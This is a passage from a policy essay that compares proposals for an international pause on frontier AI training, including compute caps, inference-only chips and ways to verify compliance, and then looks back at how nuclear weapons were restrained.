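| Size of training run | Rule |
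|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

Heron, the imaginary model that finds software flaws, would need 500 times the permitted compute, so its 100-day run would pass the limit in under five hours. The limit is slightly below what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the frontier in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because they expect better methods to get more out of the same compute. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, which forced them to scrap warships.

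To get approval for a mid-sized training run, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods from an approved list, and inspectors could ask for copies of the unfinished model.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size could complete a training run of 10²² FLOP in a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. Members would have 120 days to register their chips and move them to declared sites. Companies would still own their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely.

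Developers could keep running and selling the models they already had. Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable because, in August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer. That assumption looks weaker now that METR's work inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 has suggested that the company's own use of AI caused most of a large speed-up in its progress. If so, the treaty would have to control inference too, which Scher and colleagues accept would require more intrusive inspections.

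### Who would be in charge, and until when?

An executive council would run the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would track chips, oversee training runs and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

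Smaller countries would have little say. A Brazilian hospital group that wanted to train a mid-sized medical model might need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector, but Brazil would have no vote on the rules. Scher and colleagues defend the small council, arguing that it can act quickly and that no agreement can work without the United States and China. The council could add members or invite others to its discussions. Countries that joined the treaty could buy AI chips, which it would normally deny to non-members.

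That may be a good bargain for a country with no large data centres, because it gives up no frontier models of its own. France or the United Arab Emirates would give up more. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, but China would not accept Taiwan as a party. The draft suggests copying nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through a separate arrangement although it isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

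A more serious objection is that the treaty would concentrate power. It would gather chips into known places and let officials question researchers and track where they work. A government could use all this against critics or commercial rivals. Scher and colleagues admit the danger and would reduce it by keeping officials' powers narrow, requiring openness and having several countries share control. They still think the present course is worse. They estimate that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, control might rest with one to ten people.

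The strength of this reply depends on how soon superintelligence could arrive. If it is a few years away, temporary supervision by two rival governments seems much less dangerous than permanent control by a handful of executives. If it is many decades away, people would live under surveillance all that time to prevent something that wasn't imminent. The two governments would also restrain each other only where their interests differ, and both might favor a rule that kept powerful AI from everyone else.

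The treaty has no fixed end date, and the halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong protection against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power.

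These conditions may be hard to meet during a halt. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, but under the treaty they would have models from before the halt and small new ones. The monitored project would help, but someone would first have to judge it safe enough to start. Changing the limits requires agreement between Washington and Beijing, so either could keep them in place indefinitely. A country that lost patience could withdraw, so the draft lets the council cap chip production to prevent countries from stockpiling chips before they leave.

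### Limits on research

Because better training methods would weaken the FLOP limits, the draft also restricts research into training general-purpose models more efficiently, spreading training over many small sites, and designing or manufacturing better AI chips. Officials would classify each restricted topic as controlled or banned. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research.

Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and hope the harm outside AI will be negligible. They would leave researchers free to work on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate models. They estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, and that only hundreds of people may be critical to frontier development.

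The restrictions on chips would probably have much wider effects. The most relevant hardware companies employ around a million people, and TSMC uses some of the same processes for phone chips and AI chips. A ban on better ways of making AI chips could therefore slow progress in phones and laptops too.

In the United States, a ban on AI research could also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects publication. American law has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of them. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such a rule is constitutional. A ban on AI research would affect many more people and would very likely end up in court.

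### What would happen to a country that broke the rules?

A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation, which would be due within five days. It could also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the council agreed, inspectors would get in within 24 hours. A government that waited for the explanation before requesting an inspection might therefore lose up to six days, plus the time the council took to decide. The Colossus 2 data center could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about nine days. Inspectors should already be stationed at a site that large, but the example shows how quickly a dispute would have to be settled to stop a run before it finished.

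The veto is a bigger weakness. The council must agree unanimously to an inspection, and apparently also to a finding that someone has broken the treaty. China and the United States, the two main members, could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. Each would still receive everything the technical body learned and could act on its own intelligence, but it would have to detect and respond to the other's violations largely by itself.

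Penalties would start with sanctions, visa bans and seized assets. As a last resort, members could take what the draft calls protective actions, which include sabotage by hackers, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. These actions would have to be necessary and proportionate, and members could not use them to take territory or overthrow a government. Members could also take them against non-members.

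These clauses could start a war, especially because even a run just above the limit would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. That would include a company in a non-member country repeating DeepSeek-V3's training run, even though people have used that model safely since 2024. The draft bases protective actions on the right of self-defence, but the UN Charter provides for self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. A non-member would also not have consented to the treaty.

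Supporters reply that war is a risk even without a treaty. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* notes that Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt has co-written a paper arguing that countries might go to war to stop a rival's superintelligence. A treaty would at least make clear in advance which actions could lead to the use of force, and would require milder measures first except in emergencies. This is a fair argument about the United States and China, which might otherwise misread each other. It offers less reassurance to a weak country outside the treaty, which the two powers would find easier to attack than each other.

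The essay proposes eliminating all AI compute, so that governments have less reason to spy on whoever still has it. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and shutting down their production, and estimated that a country breaking the treaty might then take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They decided that if inspectors could monitor the chips, these measures would not be worth losing the benefits of existing AI.

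### The hardwired pause

The hardwired pause would keep most of those benefits by changing which chips are made. Two of its authors, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, describe it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and make "inference-only" chips instead. Governments would monitor the old chips and retire them once enough new ones were available. Fithian and Holliday think this could hold back frontier training for about ten years.

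Inference reads a model's weights without changing them, so a chip built only for inference can omit some of the operations that training needs. Engineers can also build the weights permanently into the silicon. *Hardwired*, a newsletter article on the Toronto start-up Taalas, describes a chip that runs a single small model with eight billion weights. Taalas claims the chip runs this model 74 times faster than Nvidia's H200, but nobody had published independent tests when the article appeared. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 of these chips.

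Such chips are a poor investment today because a better model usually comes out soon. Fithian and Holliday, writing in Mint with the economist Barry Eichengreen, argue that a pause would solve this problem by keeping the same models in use for longer. But nobody could rewrite the etched weights if the model turned out to have a dangerous flaw. The Taalas chip has some memory for small add-on adjustments, which operators could use to correct certain faults. For others, they might have to filter the model's answers or replace the hardware.

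A more flexible inference-only chip would avoid that problem but make it easier to hide training. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into generating attempts at a task, which is inference. A violator could do that part openly on inference-only chips and would need only a small hidden stock of old chips to update the weights. Requiring chips that run only approved models would therefore be safer, and Holliday suggests chips could be restricted this way.

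The plan assumes that the United States and China both want a pause, as long as each can confirm that the other has stopped. It also assumes that they can find and register the vast majority of existing chips, and that frontier training will continue to need a lot of hardware. Fithian says that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, which would be hard to disguise. How long the pause could last depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

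Stopping chip production looks feasible because there are so few suppliers, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. *We need a hardware moratorium now* favours controlling production over controlling use because a chip factory is harder to hide than a data centre. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments that don't trust the monitoring of ordinary chips may have to switch those chips off and lose the benefits of inference. Inference-only chips would reduce that risk.

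But the factories would still exist. At Nvidia's 2026 shipping rate, eleven days of output would fill a site the size of Colossus 2. A country that controlled the factories and went back to making training chips would need months to get the first ones, but after that it could catch up quickly. The hardwired pause would therefore delay a country that openly broke the treaty less than dismantling the industry would, and it would require strict inspections at every advanced chip plant.

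#### Could two rivals keep it up for ten years?

Fithian and his co-authors rely on the fact that the two governments would face the same choice again and again. A country that cheats gains now but loses the other's cooperation later. Take the version of the earlier game in which racing alone is worth 5, mutual restraint 4 and mutual racing 2. Suppose a cheat gains for one period, after which both countries race for good, and let δ be how much a government values the next period compared with this one. Restraint is then the better choice when

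4 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2δ ÷ (1 − δ)

which is true whenever δ is at least one-third. Even a fairly impatient government would keep to the agreement.

Patience can't sustain the agreement if one secret training run gives the cheating country a permanent advantage, because that country would then get a payoff of 5 in every period. The other country would have to respond before the run finished.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time to respond to a secret project shrinks if compute keeps growing during a pause, because the project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In one example, an agreement is sustainable only through month 18.9. Ending the production of training-capable chips would greatly slow this decline, which is probably the best argument for the hardwired pause over a cap on training alone.

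The plan would also concentrate power in its own way. The companies whose models were on the approved list would have no new competitors for a decade, and Fithian and his co-authors warn that they could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. Whoever approved the models would also decide what AI could say to billions of people. China already screens chatbots' output before launch, so it would probably want a say in that decision. Fithian and his co-authors also suggest international "preserves" where scientists could use training-capable chips for openly declared work.

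### Shorter pauses and approval in steps

Other designs would require governments or companies to give up less. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty built around a global cap on training compute, and left the enforcement agency to later negotiations. The forum essay *AI breakout time* takes the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as its model and starts from how long a country would need to reach a forbidden capability after abandoning the limits. The essay attributes the deal's collapse to politics rather than its design, but politics could end an AI treaty too. Donald Trump took the United States out of the Iran deal in 2018, and he would have to negotiate any AI treaty reached before 2029.

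The AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would have the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years and then continue with better safeguards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, told Semafor in *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, "We're not exactly de-growthers." The group has also proposed a pause within the United States as a stopgap, and says one way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. That would stop companies from using their own models for research, which training caps and inference-only chips don't do.

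*Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme for approving development in steps. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses the relevant work and tells the other developers, who pause similar work. Everyone resumes after putting safeguards in place. Companies could do this voluntarily, or a law could require it.

| Design | What it limits | Who decides | How long | How it ends |
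|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Large training runs, AI research and unmonitored chips | The United States and China, each with a veto | Possibly decades | Both agree that researchers know how to build superintelligence safely |
| Hardwired pause | Chips that can train frontier models | The United States, China and other members | About ten years | Training becomes too efficient to control, or governments choose to resume |
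| Plan A | Frontier AI research | The United States and China | A couple of years | Development resumes with safeguards |
| US stopgap | Improvements to frontier models | The US government | Until longer-term rules are ready | Training resumes under those rules |
| Coordinated pausing | Work related to a dangerous capability | Developers, auditors or a regulator | Different each time | Developers meet the safety conditions |

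Coordinated pausing disrupts development least if AI turns out to be safe, because nothing stops until a test fails. But by then the dangerous model exists and somebody could steal it. Pausing also relies on tests that have missed failures before. A compute cap avoids both problems, but it also stops many harmless models. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

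### Would governments ever agree?

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign their treaty. Semafor's columnist compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Even Amodei, who wants AI to go slower, considers the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* suggests that the world may no longer be able to stop AI's advance but can still govern it.

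*Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and investors expect a return on that money. A treaty that let companies keep selling today's models would cost them much less than one that made them switch off their chips, but it would still ruin the plans of anyone who had borrowed to train much larger models.

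Each side may also suspect the other's motives. When Anthropic called in June 2026 for AI laboratories to slow down or pause, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a share listing days earlier. Some Chinese officials might see an American treaty proposal as a way to protect the American lead. But the United States would give up that lead under the MIRI draft, which gives China a reason to be interested and Washington a reason to refuse.

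The political obstacles to a treaty may not be permanent. Carlsmith argues that political will might change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, and that governments have made efforts on this scale before. Holliday expects that an attack by AI on critical infrastructure could quickly change what policymakers consider reasonable. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors visit each other's missile sites despite their deep distrust.

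A government that waits for such a shock may find a treaty harder to enforce, because there will be more chips to track and perhaps secret projects to find. MIRI therefore also proposes starting with confidence-building and openness between governments, then adding the limits as support grows. The US-China dialogue and incident channel announced in September 2026 would fit the first stage. A useful next step might be for both governments to list their largest data centres, since Scher and colleagues suggest that registration could begin with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and move down to smaller ones.

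## Could violations be detected, and how long would a limit hold?

Inspectors could probably keep track of large, declared data centres with methods that mostly exist. Proving that nobody has a hidden one would be much harder, and it gets harder every year as better training methods let smaller sites do dangerous work.

*How to Catch a GPU* divides the task into three parts. Inspectors must make sure that known chips do only permitted work, that every new chip goes to a monitored site and that no existing chips stay hidden. The eight proposals it compares focus mostly on known chips. One of them, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, which seems sensible for a system that a hostile government may try to beat.

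The readiness judgements in this table are based mainly on Barnett and colleagues and on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Who bought new chips and where they went | Companies have records, but a treaty would need a shared register |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use |
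| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | Utilities have the records |
| Site inspections | How many chips a site has and whether they are on | No technical obstacle |
| Devices attached to chips | Whether a site's work matches what its operator declared | Proposed, with research still to do |
| Checks built into chips | What each chip has run | Basic security features exist, but not versions that a rival state could trust |
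| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false declarations | Could start soon |
| Intelligence agencies | Any of the above | In use |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates methods that need the suspected country's permission from those that need little or none. Satellites and spies need no permission, but satellite images can't show what a chip is computing. Inspectors can learn much more, but only if the government lets them in.

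### New chips and old chips

New chips are easier to track. Inspectors could follow each AI chip from the factory through packaging and testing to a declared data centre, because so few companies make the critical parts. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips because AI chips have large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. Under their draft treaty, a plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a secret factory for frontier chips as infeasible today, because such plants are so large and complex.

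Some chips could still go missing on the way to a data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Existing chips are harder to track. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only about 15%. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with legal powers should do better. Even after more tracing, perhaps a million chips would have no known owner. They are probably scattered, but in the worst case they could fill a site as large as Colossus 2.

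Satellites can find many of the large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building that size. At a tenth of the size, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's. In one test, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, but the sample was tiny and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

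Electricity records have the same weakness. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and inspectors could plausibly visit them all, along with the smelters and factories that use power just as steadily. But between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, as do many ordinary businesses, so inspecting every site above that level would be much harder.

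*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that outsiders can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government deliberately conceals it, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. In 100 days, 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 86 times the limit in the MIRI draft. However, AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, and the owner of a hidden stock couldn't easily replace them.

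Finding the chips would take time even if every government cooperated. Scher and colleagues expect governments to register sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow up to two years for clusters of 16 to 100. Yet their draft treaty gives members 120 days to register all clusters above 16. Honest governments would probably miss that deadline, and their rivals might find it hard to tell slow work from cheating.

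### What are the known chips doing?

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to find out what the chips are running. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe three technical methods for overseeing sites that use thousands of chips for several months.

Security features inside a chip could log its activity. A network tap could intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the work the operator declared. Power meters and other sensors could estimate the site's total computing, and inspectors could rerun samples of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trusted. If the results matched and the declared work accounted for all the computing, a secret training run would be unlikely.

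Some chips already have security features of this kind, but an operator could probably get around all three methods until researchers improve them considerably. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Scher and colleagues think it would take another two to five years to develop built-in checks that could withstand a state secretly trying to defeat them, and one or two more years to fit them to existing chips.

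Until then, a treaty would rely on on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and restrictions on the equipment. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a company limited to slow cables could run a model but not train a large one. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

Monitoring can also be abused. A network tap might expose trade secrets, and a tool that switches off illegal training could switch off a rival's hospital software. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing the data in ways that keep it confidential and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

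To enforce a limit on capabilities, inspectors would also need to confirm that the model they test is the one the developer uses. MIRI describes techniques that could catch a developer substituting a weaker model. But it says that AI is advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test it, so inspectors might test the right model and still miss what it can do.

### People who might talk

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Foreign inspectors could interview researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present. Lie detectors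 would add little, because scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose large projects than small ones. If each participant independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, a project with 500 people would have about a 92% chance of exposure, and one with 20 people would have about a 10% chance. A government would choose people it trusted, so the real chances are probably lower.

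Intelligence agencies can look for unusual hiring, chip rentals and communications. They may convince their own government that a rival is cheating but be unable to show anyone else the evidence without exposing a source. This would matter if the treaty required other countries to agree on a response.

Baker and colleagues recommend using several methods at once, so that a weakness in one doesn't ruin the whole system. If three independent methods each caught half of all violations, only one violation in eight would escape all three. Real methods aren't fully independent, since a government that can hide a building may also be good at keeping its staff quiet.

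### What sixteen chips could do

The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, such a cluster performs

16 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP a day

A violator would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft requires approval, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. They would have to keep the project secret and the chips working for those two years, and the finished model would still be well below today's frontier, so the margin looks reasonable.

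The margin is much thinner for modifying existing models, because sixteen chips could reach the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for such work in about ten weeks. A slightly larger cluster of a hundred H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under four months rather than two years, and satellites would be very unlikely to find it. At this scale, inspectors would depend on sales records and informants.

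### How soon could a small run match today's frontier?

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, a hidden run of size C can match a model that took F to train after

years = ln(F ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)

Here F is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's training run. A run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is 500 times smaller. The table also includes two hidden sites that run for 100 days.

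| Hidden run | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 3.7 years | 2.3 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.6 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |

A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of that size immediately, so how long a limit lasts depends as much on the size of the largest site a country can hide as on the pace of research.

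Scher and colleagues take the rate of 3 from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared language models released over about a decade. They found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. This range corresponds to values of g from about 1.8 to 5.3, so a rate of 6 would be slightly above it.

Rates as high as 16 or 60 are possible if progress includes gains that measures of text prediction can miss, such as those from reinforcement learning and distilling stronger models. An estimate based on how soon a smaller training run matches an older model's test scores includes those gains and is likely to be higher. But some of the gains depend on having a stronger model to copy, and a halt would stop developers from producing new stronger models.

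Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2. An advance that large, on top of the usual threefold yearly gain, would cut it by a factor of about 22 in one year. Such a year would be hard to predict from average rates.

Automated AI research could make the fast rates normal. If AI makes research on methods s times as fast, the annual saving in compute rises from a factor of 3 to a factor of 3ˢ. At double speed the factor would be 9, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match Grok 4 in 2.8 years rather than 5.7. A factor of 60 would require research at about 3.7 times its usual speed. METR's finding that AI at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before makes the 2.8-year figure plausible, although METR measured task performance, not savings in compute.

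The formula may overstate the danger from small runs. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. If small runs gain less from them, a hidden project would need longer. Matching Grok 4 also falls short of building superintelligence. At a rate of 3, a model that would need ten times as much compute with today's methods would take 2.1 years longer to reach. However, a violator who started from an existing model's weights could skip much of the work.

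### Why limit research as well?

If research continued, the treaty would have to lower its compute limits every year to hold capability constant. If the limits fell by a factor of three each year, the largest cluster the treaty could leave unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100-equivalents to one in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

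*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the limit, lowering it whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. This would keep the rule up to date, but inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. Restricting research would slow the fall in the compute that dangerous training needs, so the limit would not have to drop as quickly.

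The case for research limits is weaker if research needs a lot of compute, because a cap on chips would then also slow the development of better methods. The evidence is mixed. About half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, according to a 2025 analysis by Peter Barnett that Scher cites. Under the MIRI draft, researchers could run those experiments without declaring their chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a secret team would eventually need more compute to find out which ones were worth using.

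Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban. Inspectors could work full-time inside former AI laboratories, and an AI system could search a company's code for banned methods and report only what looked illegal. Developers would still train mid-sized models with official approval, and inspectors could test those models. If one performed much better than its compute and approved methods could explain, someone would probably have found a better method. Testing models this way is one of the more promising ideas because inspectors wouldn't have to catch researchers at work.

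A limit would also hold longer because few people can advance the frontier and most of them would obey the law. Scher informally guesses that a credible ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress fell in proportion, even the 10% figure would stretch the 5.7 years to 57. That is probably too optimistic, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas. If progress fell only to a third of its former speed, the limit would last about 17 years.

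AI systems that can do research would make a ban on human research much less effective. A government can interview a few thousand people, but anyone can copy an AI system, and small ones run on ordinary computers. But closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people. Developers could train their models to refuse banned research, a measure Barnett and colleagues consider technically ready. Refusals are less reliable in open-weight models because users can retrain the models.

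*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* responds to Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, who fear that any long ban would require a global police state, partly because better methods might let human-level AI run on a personal computer. The essay argues that such fears have not come true with other technologies. This reply is more convincing for a ban of five or ten years than for one of several decades, because the number of machines that people could use to break the rules would keep growing unless the limits on research worked very well.

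### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that abandons a limit needs to reach the forbidden capability. The other parties have to notice, agree on a response and carry it out within that time. Suppose a forbidden training run would take a country 300 days with all its chips. If others noticed after 30 days and took another 60 to agree on a response, they would have 210 days left to carry it out.

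A pause that started two years later might leave almost no time. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. If the country's own supply grew as fast and methods improved threefold a year, the same run would take

300 ÷ (10 × 9) ≈ 3.3 days

A real breakout would take longer than this, because the country would also have to run experiments and repair failures. But better AI models would help with that work too, and governments might have built secret data centres by then. Scher and colleagues think large ones probably don't exist yet.

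This is a serious problem for Bostrom's advice to build quickly and pause late. Researchers might learn more from a more capable system, but inspectors would have far less time to catch anyone who went further. To keep the option of a late pause, governments would need to register chips and test inspection methods well in advance.

A treaty can lengthen breakout time by limiting how many chips exist or by slowing research. Concentrating the chips in a few known sites also helps, because other countries can watch those sites and disable them if necessary. This does less to stop the government that controls the sites, which could expel the inspectors and start training at once. Other countries would easily detect this, but whether the limit held would depend on how quickly they could respond.

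### Would a pause end in a sudden jump?

The growth in chips and methods that shortens breakout time also creates the overhang that critics of a pause fear. Suppose governments banned only large training runs for two years. The largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year, so if chip supply kept up, developers could use 25 times as much compute after the ban. With methods nine times as efficient, the next models could be trained with 225 times as much effective compute as the last ones before the pause. Safety researchers would have had no intermediate models to study, and society would have had no time to adapt to them.

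AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which something external had stopped a technology while its inputs kept improving, and progress had then caught up quickly. The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 and didn't properly resume until 1963, when a car first broke the record with a jet engine, a technology developed for aircraft in the meantime. Speeds then rose very fast for two years but didn't quite return to the old trend.

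The US Navy between the world wars came up as another possible example of overhang in a forum discussion of the essay *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* But the other great powers' navies didn't follow the same pattern, and fleet size probably depends more on international politics than on technology.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and the groups that won a temporary one usually try to extend it. Investors and skilled people move to other fields. Suppliers who lose a major customer have less reason to improve their products. AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one.

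Only a few of the technologies in the search had been stopped by something external, and only those could have shown an overhang, so the search is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests. A reader of AI Impacts also objected that progress in many technologies depends mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

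Whether it would get cheaper depends on what the pause covers. The MIRI draft would let companies keep selling today's models, so they would keep buying chips and chipmakers wouldn't lose their main customers. The draft would instead limit the overhang through its controls on chip research and production. The point about investors has also weakened since AI Impacts published the essay in 2023. Anthropic, for example, now has enough cash to restart quickly even if new investors lost interest.

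An overhang is therefore a good argument against a pause that covers only large training runs, but a weaker one against a pause that also limits chips and research. Governments could reduce the jump further by raising the compute limit in steps. If they let the largest run grow fivefold a year, developers would need two years to use the 25-fold increase in compute, and inspectors would have to stay for those two years. Developers could still use any better methods immediately.

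## How were nuclear, biological and chemical weapons restrained?

Governments have tried to limit weapons of mass destruction by treaty for about a century. The limits have lasted longest where governments saw little use for the weapon, or where a powerful ally pressed them to give it up. Inspections have helped, but inspectors have also found violations that nobody managed to stop.

### The Baruch Plan

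In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, had proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants. Any country that had such a plant of its own would be in violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to judge what the plant was for. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, the committee left out any punishment to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan at the United Nations, added "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could veto.

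Under the American plan, the United States would destroy its bombs only after the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans were still armed. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning the weapons outright, which would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviets. On 30 December a UN commission adopted the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan needed Soviet consent, which never came, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

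Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined". The American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world and growing mistrust, and by mid-1946 the Americans had given up hope of an agreement. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, didn't necessarily want one. A softer line on the veto would therefore probably not have saved the plan. Whatever the voting rules, nobody could have punished the Soviet Union without risking a war. Still, Zaidi and Dafoe find it striking that such a radical idea became official policy, even if some of its supporters were cynical.

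### The non-proliferation bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals for the time being, while the other parties promise never to acquire any. In return, the treaty gives them a right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits every party to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, according to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

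Countries without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors compare a plant's records with the material on site, and use seals, cameras and samples to check that none has gone missing. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, either amount being roughly enough for one bomb, in time for other countries to react.

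Accounting for declared nuclear material doesn't reveal secret plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared material. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access but is voluntary.

The world has had fewer nuclear powers than well-informed people once expected. In March 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine. This doesn't prove that the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked, since Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, and he was arguing for a nuclear test ban at the time.

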